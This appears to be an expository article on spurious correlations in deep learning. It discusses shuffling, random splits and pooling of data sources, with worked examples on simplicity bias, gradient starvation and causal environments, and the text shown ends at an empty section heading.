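# Spurious correlations and the shuffling of training data: whether pooling everything is the right default for deep networks

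## What does shuffling do, and why is it the default?

Shuffling means putting examples into random order before training a model on them. With neural networks, it usually goes together with merging. Engineers combine photographs, medical scans or sentences from many places into one large set, drop the record of where each item came from, and train a network to make as few errors as possible on the mixture. This is called pooled training, and it is the ordinary way to build a classifier. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) objected to the merging in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They argued that the record of origin contains information about which patterns will still hold in a new place, and that a network trained on the pool has no access to it. Several later methods keep the sources apart during training, but researchers still disagree about whether they do better than pooling.

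### Risk, environments and spurious correlations

A classifier $f$ takes an input $X$, say a photograph, and predicts a label $Y$, say "cow" or "camel". A loss function $\ell$ gives each prediction a penalty, larger for worse mistakes. The *risk* of the classifier is its expected loss over the distribution that supplies the examples:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right].$$

Nobody can compute this number, because nobody has the whole distribution. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) instead chooses the model with the lowest average loss on $n$ training examples. This assumes that the data are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that every example is a separate draw from one fixed distribution and that future examples will be drawn from the same one. If that holds, and the model has not simply memorised its training set, low average loss in training means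 low risk afterwards. In their survey *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) count ERM among the few principles behind the field's large advances. The first deployment problem they list is the loss of accuracy when the distribution shifts.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate such a loss with a thought experiment in which a network is trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in the training pictures stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach. The link between grass and cows is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in the training data but nobody expects it to hold in new conditions. The link between the animal's shape and the label is, one hopes, a *stable correlation*,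 which holds in new conditions too. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) *generalisation* is accuracy on data from a distribution that differs from the training distribution, such as the beach pictures.

An *environment* is a subset of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital, one camera or one country. Each environment $e$ has its own distribution and therefore its own risk $R^e(f)$. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and in 90% of those from another. This small difference shows that the link between grass and cows varies by place. If the two sets are equally large, merging them gives a single figure of 85%, which no longer shows that variation.

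In symbols, Arjovsky and colleagues want a classifier with a low value of

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ includes environments that nobody has sampled yet. ERM on pooled data has a different target. It minimises an average of the risks in the sampled environments, in which each source weighs as much as its share of the examples. A classifier can do very well on that average and badly in a place that contributed few examples to it, or none.

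### Three acts under one name

"Shuffling" can mean three things. *Random order* means that the training algorithm visits the examples in a random sequence. *Random splitting* means assigning examples to the training and test sets at random. *Pooling* means merging the data sources and discarding the source labels. People often do all three in a few lines of code, which makes it easy to defend pooling with an argument that only supports random order.

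The dispute is about pooling and, in part, random splitting. Random order is hardly disputed, since methods that train on separate environments still shuffle the examples within each one. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves assume that examples within an environment are i.i.d.

### Random order during training

Networks learn by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). At each step the algorithm takes one example or a small batch, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest), and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. If the algorithm draws its examples uniformly at random from the full training set, their gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the whole set. This means that single steps are noisy, but their errors average to zero.

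This is the textbook argument for random order, and strictly speaking it applies to a procedure that few people use. Training software normally permutes the dataset at the start of each pass, or *epoch*, and then works through the list, so that every example comes up exactly once. Mishchenko, Khaled and Richtárik (2020), in *Random Reshuffling*, point out that steps of this kind are biased. After the first step of an epoch, the current parameters depend on which examples the algorithm has already used, and the examples still to come are no longer a fair sample given those parameters. The bias does little harm because it cancels over the epoch as a whole. Mishchenko and colleagues made this precise for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum $x_*$. With step size $\gamma$ and examples in the order $\pi$, the parameters after $i$ steps of an epoch settle near

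$$x_*^i = x_* - \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} \nabla f_{\pi_j}(x_*),$$

where $\nabla f_{\pi_j}(x_*)$ is the gradient that example $\pi_j$ contributes at the minimum. Over all $n$ examples these gradients add up to zero. The parameters therefore wander away from the minimum during the epoch and come back towards the end of it.

How far the weights wander depends on the order of the examples. In a random sequence, gradients that point in opposite directions alternate, so their sum stays small. If the examples are sorted by source, the gradients may point the same way for thousands of steps before the next source begins. Mishchenko and colleagues compared reshuffling every epoch, shuffling once at the start, and using a fixed, unshuffled order. In their error bound, the noise term is $n$ times larger for the fixed order. In their experiments, which used logistic regression on three public datasets,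 shuffling once did almost as well as reshuffling every epoch, while the unshuffled order did much worse. They also sampled 500,000 permutations of one dataset and judged the chance of drawing a bad one negligible.

A toy example shows how this drift leads to forgetting. Suppose a model is a single number $x$, trained with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(x-a)^2$ on 50 examples with $a=0$ from one hospital and 50 with $a=1$ from another. The average loss is lowest at $x=0.5$. With a step size of 0.1, one pass through the examples sorted by hospital takes $x$ from 0.5 down to 0.003 and then up to 0.995, so the model ends the epoch fitting the second hospital but not the first. If the examples are shuffled, $x$ usually stays within 0.2 of 0.5. The corresponding failure in neural networks is called *catastrophic forgetting*. A network that trains on one class or source, and then only on another, overwrites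 parameters it needed for the first. Mixing the examples prevents this because the network returns to each source before updates from the others can undo what it learned. The convex theory explains the drift but can't be used to predict how much a deep network will forget, because the network's loss has many minima and its parameters may not return to the one they left.

The theory also had an awkward gap until recently. For losses that are smooth and convex, the known guarantees for random reshuffling held only for step sizes below about $1/(nL)$, where $L$ bounds how quickly the gradient can change. Plain SGD tolerates steps of about $1/L$. With a million examples the proofs thus demanded steps a million times smaller, and nobody trains that way. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed the restriction. For any step size $\eta$ up to the order of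 $1/L$, the expected error after $K$ epochs is at most of the order of

$$\frac{D^2}{\eta n K} + \min\{1, \eta n L\}\,\eta\,\sigma_*^2,$$

where $D$ is the distance from the starting point to the minimum and $\sigma_*^2$ is the variance of the single-example gradients at the minimum. The bound for plain SGD is the same formula without the "min" factor. That factor never exceeds 1, so the guarantee for reshuffling is never worse, and it is strictly better for small steps.

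Neural networks, however, have non-convex losses. For these, Mishchenko and colleagues proved only that the gradient becomes small at some point in training, and only for step sizes that shrink with $n$. The case for random order in deep networks depends more on long practice than on proof.

Researchers have also tried ordering the data instead of shuffling it. *Curriculum learning* presents easy examples first, as a teacher would. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tested this by training more than 25,000 models. They scored the difficulty of each image by how consistently a reference model classified it correctly after training on other images. They then listed the images from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or in random order, and a "pacing function" set how much of the list the network could train on at each stage. The random order served as a control, because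 the training set still grew over time but the order didn't depend on difficulty.

Wu and colleagues tried 180 pacing functions with each of the three orders on the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ran ordinary training 540 times for comparison. Many of the schedules beat the average ordinary run. But the best of several hundred attempts will beat an average by luck alone, so Wu and colleagues gave ordinary training the same number of chances by dividing its runs into 180 groups of three and taking the best group. No schedule beat that group by a statistically significant margin. On CIFAR-10, the unordered control had the highest mean accuracy of the schedules.

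Easy-first order did help when training was very short or labels were noisy. With 1,760 or 352 steps instead of the usual 35,200, curricula beat ordinary training, and their advantage grew as the budget shrank. Easy-first training also won by a large margin when Wu and colleagues scrambled between 20% and 80% of the labels. At two of the noise levels, though, the best schedules in effect left out the mislabelled images, so the benefit seems to come from using order to select data. Wu and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to tasks unlike the ones they studied.

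Newer evidence from language models is limited and mixed. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), random order matched or exceeded the curriculum's best score at three of five stages, but its results varied more from epoch to epoch, and in one epoch all fifteen of the model's outputs failed. In a small test in *Statistical Properties of the King Wen Sequence* (2026), a random shuffle beat both the original sequence and every sorted one. A review, *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), criticises experiments for rarely separating the effect of the order from that of the optimiser's internal state, which carries averages of past gradients across any change of schedule. These findings give little reason to abandon random order as the default, and they don't bear on whether to keep the source labels.

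### Random splits and what they hide

To estimate how well a classifier will do, engineers hold back part of the data and measure accuracy on it. If they choose that part at random, it has the same distribution as the training data, apart from sampling noise, so the measured accuracy is a fair estimate of accuracy on new data from that distribution. A non-random split can distort the estimate for reasons unrelated to the classifier, for instance when one part happens to be harder.

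MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits on which researchers have compared classifiers since the 1990s, was made this way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had gathered digits from Census Bureau employees and high-school students, intending the employees' digits for training and the students' for testing. According to a copy of the dataset's original web page, *MNIST doc*, the employees' digits were much cleaner and easier to recognise. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) adds that NIST also used different methods to cut the digits out of the two groups' forms. A classifier could therefore do poorly on the test merely because it had never seen high-school students' handwriting. The makers of MNIST, whom the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) names as Burges, Cortes and LeCun, held that an experiment's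 result should not depend on which samples were used for training and which for testing. They mixed the groups, and the MNIST training set has 30,000 digits from each.

The makers of MNIST mixed the groups of writers but kept each writer's digits on one side of the split. *Cold Case* (2019), by Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou, recounts that the digits of the first 250 of the 500 writers in NIST's test set went into the new training set, and those of the other 250 into the new test set. MNIST therefore measures how well a classifier reads new writers from familiar groups, whereas NIST's own split had measured, perhaps by accident, how well it reads an unfamiliar group. The choice was sensible for comparing learning algorithms, which was what the makers of MNIST wanted to do. An office that planned to train a classifier on its clerks' handwriting and then use it on schoolchildren's would have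 learned more from NIST's split.

Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, turn this into a rule: the test data should differ from the training data as much as the data in actual use will. In speech processing, their field, a system that will be used on new speakers must be tested on new speakers, because a model that has adapted to particular voices will score well on other clips of the same voices. They also describe a failure that no random split can reveal. If a clinic records its patients in one room and the healthy control subjects in another, a classifier can learn the sound of the rooms. The test score stays high because the training and test sets come from the same recordings, and performance collapses only on recordings from elsewhere. Ferrer and colleagues mention a simple check, which is to train a classifier on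 only the silent stretches of the audio. If it beats chance, the recording conditions predict the label.

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) measured how large the gap can become in medical imaging. They started from breast MRI scans of more than 900 cancer patients at one university hospital and trained networks to distinguish image slices that contain a tumour from slices that do not. The hospital's scanners had two magnetic field strengths, 1.5 and 3 tesla. In one experiment, they chose the training and validation data so that the tumour slices all came from one field strength and the tumour-free slices all came from the other. The test set was 150 randomly chosen patients, without this link. They repeated the experiment with other properties in place of field strength, and with patients chosen at random. The table gives accuracy for a convolutional network (ResNet-50)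 and a vision transformer (ViT-B).

| Property tied to the label in training and validation | ResNet-50, validation | ResNet-50, test | ViT-B, validation | ViT-B, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (400 random training patients) | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Patient's ethnicity | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Scanner's field strength | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

Because field strength was tied to the label, the networks had learned to recognise the scanner, though Won and colleagues could not see the difference in the images. Ten repetitions with different patients gave similar results, with validation accuracy near 100% and test accuracy near 50%. The validation score did not reveal the problem because field strength was tied to the label in the validation data too.

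Won and colleagues planted the link and made it total, so the experiment doesn't show how often real hospital data contain one as strong. The ethnicity row shows that a total link can also do much less harm. Every patient came from the same hospital, so the steady results in the top row are evidence only about that hospital's future patients. Won and colleagues describe random splitting as a way to keep spurious correlations from arising. It does keep the split itself from creating one, but a correlation already in the dataset passes undiminished into every part of the split.

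### Pooling the sources

Pooling gives a network more examples and a wider range of conditions than any single source, which is often small. It also avoids the need to decide what counts as a source, which is not always obvious. And if future data will resemble the mixture, ERM on the mixture targets the right quantity, the average loss on that future data. For example, if half of a digit reader's users are clerks and half are students, and its training data has the same mix, leaving out who wrote each digit doesn't reduce its average accuracy.

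The difficulty lies in the condition about the future. In *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance*, a set of lecture slides on the same research, Bottou says that engineers in the 1990s carefully curated training sets to cover every case of interest, and that classifiers trained this way were used to read bank cheques. By the 2010s datasets had become too large to curate so carefully, and nobody could be sure any longer that the pooled data matched the conditions of use. He summarises the objection as "Nature does not shuffle the data. We do!" People collect records at different times and places, in different experimental settings and with different biases, then shuffle them and treat the result as i.i.d. In that sense the makers of a pooled dataset partly create its i.i.d. property, and there is no reason to expect new data from outside to share it. In the example Arjovsky and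 colleagues give, MNIST, mixing the writers brought the training and test distributions closer together but discarded the information about what stays stable from one writer to the next.

Bottou also calls shuffling a loss of information, but the loss comes from pooling data without recording each example's source. If the table has a source column, shuffled rows can be sorted back by source. MNIST lacked this information for about two decades. The exact procedure for deriving its digits from NIST's data had been lost, so Yadav and Bottou had to reconstruct it and match images one by one to trace each digit to its writer. Keeping a source column would have taken almost no effort, and nobody would have had to use it in training.

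Another example in Bottou's slides shows how such a column could be used. A 2014 network that recognised actions in photographs was right about 70% of the time, but it tended to report a phone call whenever a person was near a phone. That guess is usually right for photographs, because people seldom photograph someone who is merely standing near a phone. Bottou calls the network statistically correct but says it misses the point. The correlation is weaker in film frames, because a film also shows the moments just before and after a call. A learning algorithm could detect this difference if the photographs and film frames were kept separate, but if they were pooled, it would find only a single correlation of intermediate strength.

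The example also resolves a puzzle that Bottou raises about spurious correlations. A correlation is spurious if people do not expect it to hold in future. Apart from knowledge of the subject, their only reason to doubt it is that it did not always hold in the past, yet it appears in the past data. Both can be true if the correlation was stronger in some parts of the data than in others, and source labels make it possible to check this. The check works only if the sources differ in the relevant respect. If two photo agencies equally favoured pictures of people in mid-call, their archives would show the same link between phones and calls, and keeping them separate would not help.

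## Why do networks trained on pooled data rely on spurious patterns?

The simplest reason is that spurious patterns predict the label. Suppose the presence of a phone gives the right answer for 85% of the training photographs, and the person's posture does so for 75%. A classifier that uses only posture makes more errors than one that uses only the phone, both on the training set and on new photographs from the same agencies. ERM therefore favors using the phone, which is the right choice as long as the agencies stay the same. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for regression with many inputs, where relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss when the test data come from the training distribution.

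That explanation works when the stable features are noisy or incomplete, but it doesn't cover the cows and camels. An animal's shape is enough to identify it, so a classifier doesn't need the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied tasks where the stable features were also sufficient. In one, a linear classifier had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with enough features of each digit to classify the training images perfectly. They then added one number that represented a background colour and agreed with the label more often than not. At test time they reversed this correlation. The stronger it had been in training, the lower the accuracy fell.

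This behaviour is commonly called *shortcut learning*, after *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues. Their toy example is a set of pictures of moons and stars in which the object's position also predicts the label. Many rules fit such data, so the training loss alone can't explain why a network learns the shortcut. The explanation has to come from how gradient descent selects among those rules.

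### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules before complicated ones, or instead of them. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which simplicity was measured by the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. The first number was between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single cut separated the classes. For each of the other 49 numbers, the two classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts. Any one of the 50 numbers was enough to determine the label.

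After training, Shah and colleagues scrambled some of the numbers across examples, which broke their link with the label, and measured how well the network still ranked positive examples above negative ones, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.5 when they scrambled the simple number but stayed at 1.0 when they scrambled all the others, even in a version with 249 others. Yet the networks reached 100% accuracy on the banded numbers when the simple one was removed. Image networks were tested on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, a zero with a car or a one with a truck. They used only the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

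In a further experiment, the simple number predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the banded numbers still predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple number and scored about 95% on test data from the same distribution. The reward for predictive features can't explain this, because the banded numbers were better predictors. Training accuracy was between 98% and 100%, so the networks had also fitted most of the examples where the simple number was wrong, but in a way that didn't carry over to new ones.

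It is a conjecture that real shortcuts are simple in this sense. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, which is why the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data. They define the term and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. A feature that is simple for a network may still not be obvious to a person, as the scanner's field strength in the breast MRI experiment showed.

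### How a majority outweighs a minority

Some training pictures usually contradict the shortcut, such as cows on sand. A small calculation shows why they often have too little influence. Let the shape feature be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let the background be +2 for grass and −2 for sand. It has the larger values because it fills more of the picture. In 90% of the examples, the majority, the background agrees with the label. In the other 10% it disagrees. The classifier adds up the two features with weights $w_{\text{shape}}$ and $w_{\text{back}}$, so the score in favour of the correct label is

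$$m_{\text{maj}} = w_{\text{shape}} + 2w_{\text{back}}, \qquad m_{\text{min}} = w_{\text{shape}} - 2w_{\text{back}}.$$

A positive score $m$ means a correct answer. With the usual logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes), each example pulls on the weights with a strength of $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is near 1 for a bad mistake and near 0 for a confident correct answer. All the examples pull $w_{\text{shape}}$ upwards, but the minority pulls $w_{\text{back}}$ down while the majority pulls it up. The table follows gradient descent from zero with a step size of 1. The last two columns show each group's pull per example multiplied by its share of the data.

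| Steps taken | $w_{\text{shape}}$ | $w_{\text{back}}$ | Majority score | Minority score | Majority's total pull | Minority's total pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.10 | −1.10 | 0.098 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 2.53 | −0.88 | 0.066 | 0.071 |
| 9 | 1.52 | 0.75 | 3.02 | 0.01 | 0.042 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 0.55 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

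After one step the classifier gets every minority picture wrong. Each minority picture now affects the weights about seven times as much as a majority picture, but majority pictures outnumber them nine to one, so the background weight keeps rising through the third step and only then starts to fall. The classifier doesn't get the minority pictures right until the ninth step, when every picture's effect on the weights is already shrinking. After 1,000 steps the background still contributes about 17% as much to the score as the shape does, and after a million steps about 8%.

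The toy classifier does recover, because its shape feature is a single clean number. A real network has to learn to detect shape from pixels, which takes much longer.

### Gradient starvation

Suppose the network has fitted the background as well as it can before it has learned anything about shape. If the background agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the examples, the network gives the correct label a probability of $p$ in the majority and $1-p$ in the minority. The total pull left for learning shape is then

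$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

The gradient for the other features was 0.5 at the start of training. It has dropped to 0.18 with $p=0.9$, to 0.02 with $p=0.99$, and to zero with a perfect shortcut. A feature that the network learns early thus reduces the gradient available for learning the others.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this *gradient starvation*. They brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats, and the trained network used brightness alone to classify them. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, later showed that a small change in the data can cause it. They trained a small network on two classes of points in a plane whose natural boundary was a curve. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, the network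 separated them along the horizontal axis and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

Their formal definition compares trained networks. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the data and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_j^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

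that is, if a stronger feature $i$ leaves a weaker response to $j$. They proved that the stronger of two features starves the other when the examples couple them slightly. The proof covers two classes and networks so wide that their output is nearly linear in their parameters, which ordinary networks only approximate.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so no gradient remains for learning chess, even though the games contain the information needed to learn it. They tried to make networks use such information by penalising large output scores, so that no single feature could drive the loss to zero. They tested the penalty on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task is to tell blond from dark hair and blond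 men make up only 0.85% of the training set. A *group* here means the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute. The penalty raised *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%.

The training used no group labels, so the pooled photographs must have contained enough information for a network to do much better on blond men. This weakens the case that only separate environments can help. However, Pezeshki and colleagues had to tune four settings to get this result. They also note that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature holds in the test data as well, because ignoring the weaker features then protects the network from overfitting.

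### Statistical and geometric skews

The slow fading in the table is an instance of what Nagarajan and colleagues call a *statistical skew*. Early in training all examples pull about equally hard, so the first steps push the spurious weight in proportion to $2p-1$, the surplus of majority examples. Later gradients could remove this weight, but they shrink as the fit improves. For easy tasks and a loss similar to the logistic one, they proved that after training time $t$ the ratio of the spurious part of the score to the stable part is at most of the order of

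$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}.$$

The logarithm in the denominator makes patience a poor remedy. Squaring the training time only halves the bound.

One experiment tested whether the skew matters in neural networks by using two copies of every image in a set, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a spurious feature that disagreed. The agreeing copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Although the duplicates added no new information, networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature, both on digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs.

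A *geometric skew* would remain even with unlimited training time. When a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent slowly approaches the *max-margin classifier*, which has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1. In the cow-and-camel table this classifier puts no weight on the background. On features of real images the outcome is different, because separating more examples takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that larger sets contain more of the rare, hard cases. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the size of the weights needed to separate the whole training set by stable features, and $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ the size needed for the minority alone. It is then cheaper to deal with the majority through a modest weight on the background and leave only the minority to the stable features. For a background feature of size 1, its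 weight obeys

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\text{min}}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}} \;\le\; w_{\text{back}} \;\le\; \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\text{min}}\|} - 1.$$

If fitting the minority examples takes weights only 4% as large as fitting the whole set, the background weight is at least 0.6. If it takes equally large weights, the upper bound on the background weight is zero and the shortcut disappears. A background weight close to 1 is dangerous because reversing the background then lowers scores by about 2, and those scores may be only 1 to begin with.

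Networks can rely on a spurious correlation that nobody would notice. In another experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, most pictures of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, but the tint was unrelated to the label. When all the test pictures were greenish, accuracy still dropped by at least 20 percentage points. They traced this drop to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. They conclude that classifiers fail under spurious correlations in more than one way, even in the simplest tasks, which makes it doubtful that one remedy will fix every failure.

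### Memorised minorities

Large networks can also memorise the examples that contradict a shortcut. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied models with more parameters than they need to fit every training example. Such a model can use the spurious feature for the majority and memorise the minority one by one from accidental details of each picture, or it can use the stable feature and memorise the examples that feature gets wrong. They hypothesised that training favours the solution that requires less memorisation.

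In a dataset of 3,000 examples with a 10% minority, a model that follows a clean spurious feature has to memorise the 300 minority examples. If the stable feature is so noisy that it points the wrong way for 16% of all examples, a model that follows it has to memorise about 480. Sagawa and colleagues proved, for a linear model of this situation, that the squared size of the weights grows with the number of minority examples in the first case and with the number of all examples in the second. Because gradient descent tends towards small weights, it favours the spurious solution if the minority is small enough, and by their theorem the worst-group error is then at least two thirds. The theorem assumes a majority of more than 99.9%, however, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

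Sagawa and colleagues also varied the width of a network trained on CelebA, giving extra weight to the small groups. The narrowest version had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. The widest versions fitted every training picture and had a lower average error, but they misclassified more than 60% of the worst group. Under plain ERM, which doesn't add this weight, the worst-group error was high at every size. The experiment therefore shows that increasing a network's size can undo the benefit of extra weighting, a common remedy, but not that pooled training gets worse as networks grow.

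### Learning rates and other settings

These mechanisms all depend on how training proceeds, so training settings should matter. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, varied the learning rate, or step size, across artificial, semi-artificial and natural image datasets. Robustness generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy over the rates they tried. In every test set except CelebA, the spurious feature had no link to the label.

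| Dataset | Spurious feature | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of a bit string | Parity of a shorter string | Fully connected | 55% | 86% |
| Double MNIST | A second, brighter digit | Fully connected | 69% | 72% |
| Double MNIST | A second, brighter digit | ResNet-50 | 42% | 96% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | A digit next to a photograph | ResNet-18 | 26% | 48% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | The type of image corruption | ResNet-18 | 35% | 48% |
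| CelebA (worst group) | An attribute tied to the label | Swin Transformer | 41% | 48% |

On Double MNIST, the range is very large for the deep network and small for the shallow one. On CelebA, the most natural of these datasets, the network still misclassified more than half of the worst group at the best rate.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. Large steps make the scores grow quickly, so a network that follows the shortcut soon assigns very high confidence to its wrong answers on the minority. In the cow-and-camel example, a step size of 2 instead of 1 gives scores of 4.2 and −2.2 after the first step. The majority's total pull is then 0.013 and the minority's is 0.090, so the second step already lowers the background weight. In their experiments, the networks in which confidently misclassified examples had at some point made up the largest part of the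 loss also had the highest final accuracy. This is a correlation, and Barsbey and colleagues say that they are far from a complete explanation.

Tuning other hyperparameters gives nearly the same best accuracy as tuning the learning rate. On MNIST-CIFAR, tuning the learning rate gave a best accuracy of 47.5%, while tuning the weight decay gave 47.1%, momentum 46.4% and batch size 46.2%. The stronger claim for large learning rates is that they also produce networks that are easy to compress. More generally, a badly tuned pooled baseline can make almost any rival method look good.

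Theoretical work suggests that tuning has limits. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input alone predicts it, and adds a simpler spurious feature. This feature competes with the true signal and eventually suppresses it, and it inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) treats a network as a sum of separate parts for stable and spurious features. In this idealised model, the make-up of the dataset and the strength of each feature govern the start of training.

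### More data from the same sources

Collecting more examples reduces errors that come from a small sample, but it does not remove a spurious correlation that exists in the source of the data. If 90% of the cows in a country's photographs stand on grass, a larger collection from that country measures the 90% more precisely. The numbers in the cow-and-camel table depend only on proportions, so they are the same for a hundred pictures as for a hundred million. The memorisation argument also holds at any scale, because ten times as many examples bring ten times as many exceptions to store under either rule, and the spurious rule still requires less memorisation. Where the stable features are noisy, even the classifier with the lowest possible average loss on the training distribution uses the shortcut.

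Changing the proportions of the groups helps, even when it means discarding most of the data. Sagawa and colleagues removed CelebA pictures at random until all four groups were the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training set. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for the best model trained on all the pictures with extra weight on the small groups. Its average error was no worse, at 11.1% against 11.3%. This method requires knowing each picture's group.

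A new source can also change the proportions if the correlation there is weaker or reversed. But once the data is pooled, the weight of its examples depends only on how many there are. Suppose a hospital supplies 10% of the scans and has the opposite link between scanner and diagnosis. As with the cows on sand, the network may learn from these scans or simply memorise them.

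## What information is lost when sources are pooled, according to the causal view?

If the link between scanner and diagnosis is reversed at one hospital, it probably depends on local practice, such as which patients the staff send to which machine. According to the causal view, such differences between sources matter because some relations in the data come from the process that produces the label and others come from processes around it. At a new hospital, the surrounding processes may change while the one that produces the label stays the same.

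### Structural equations and interventions

A *structural equation model* describes how each variable gets its value. It has one equation per variable,

$$X_i \leftarrow f_i(\mathrm{Pa}(X_i), N_i),$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(X_i)$, the *parents* of $X_i$, are its direct causes and $N_i$ is random noise, independent of the noise in the other equations. The arrow stands for an assignment, so the equation cannot be turned round as in algebra. An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others as they were.

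Kaddour and colleagues explain this with a lawn sprinkler. The season $t$ influences both how long the sprinkler runs, $d$, and how much rain falls, $r$. Sprinkler and rain together determine how slippery the pavement is, $w$. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor per variable:

$$p(t,d,r,w) = p(t)\,p(d \mid t)\,p(r \mid t)\,p(w \mid d,r).$$

A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running can infer something about the season, and therefore about the rain, but a farmer who has just switched it on by hand cannot. Switching it on by hand removes the factor $p(d \mid t)$, the probability of the sprinkler's state given the season, from the product. The other three factors stay the same, so the pavement gets wet in the same way as before.

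The causal view assumes that when one factor changes, the others stay the same. This is the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*. *Do Finetti* (2024) formulates it as the claim that changing one mechanism neither influences the others nor gives information about them. The idea goes back at least to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1944. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from genetics, where the machinery that splices genetic messages may be much the same across species, although the sequences it works on differ. The assumption is less safe where people design the system. For example, a hospital that sees sicker patients may also buy better scanners, so that two mechanisms change together.

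### Environments as interventions

On this view, photographs from a second country are the result of intervening on the first country's causal model. The equation for the background has changed, since cows there graze in different surroundings, but the equation for the label has not. Nobody has to know which equations changed or carry out an experiment. Arjovsky and colleagues count an intervention as valid if no variable causes itself through a loop, the expected label given its direct causes stays the same, and the variance of the label given those causes stays within a finite range.

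If the label's equation, $f_Y$, and the average effect of its noise stay the same, then a given set of values for the direct causes leads to the same expected label, however often those values now occur. The relation between the label and one of its effects is less stable because it also depends on the effect's own equation, which may be different in the new environment. Even a change in the causes alone can alter this relation.

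Much of this is built into the definition of a valid environment. Whether two real hospitals satisfy that definition is an empirical question, and they don't if their doctors use different criteria for the same diagnosis. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all valid environments exactly when it has the lowest possible worst-case error, and exactly when it uses only the direct causes of the label. But those environments include extreme ones, such as one in which a feature that isn't a direct cause of the label is fixed at one million.

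### Two causal directions, one distribution

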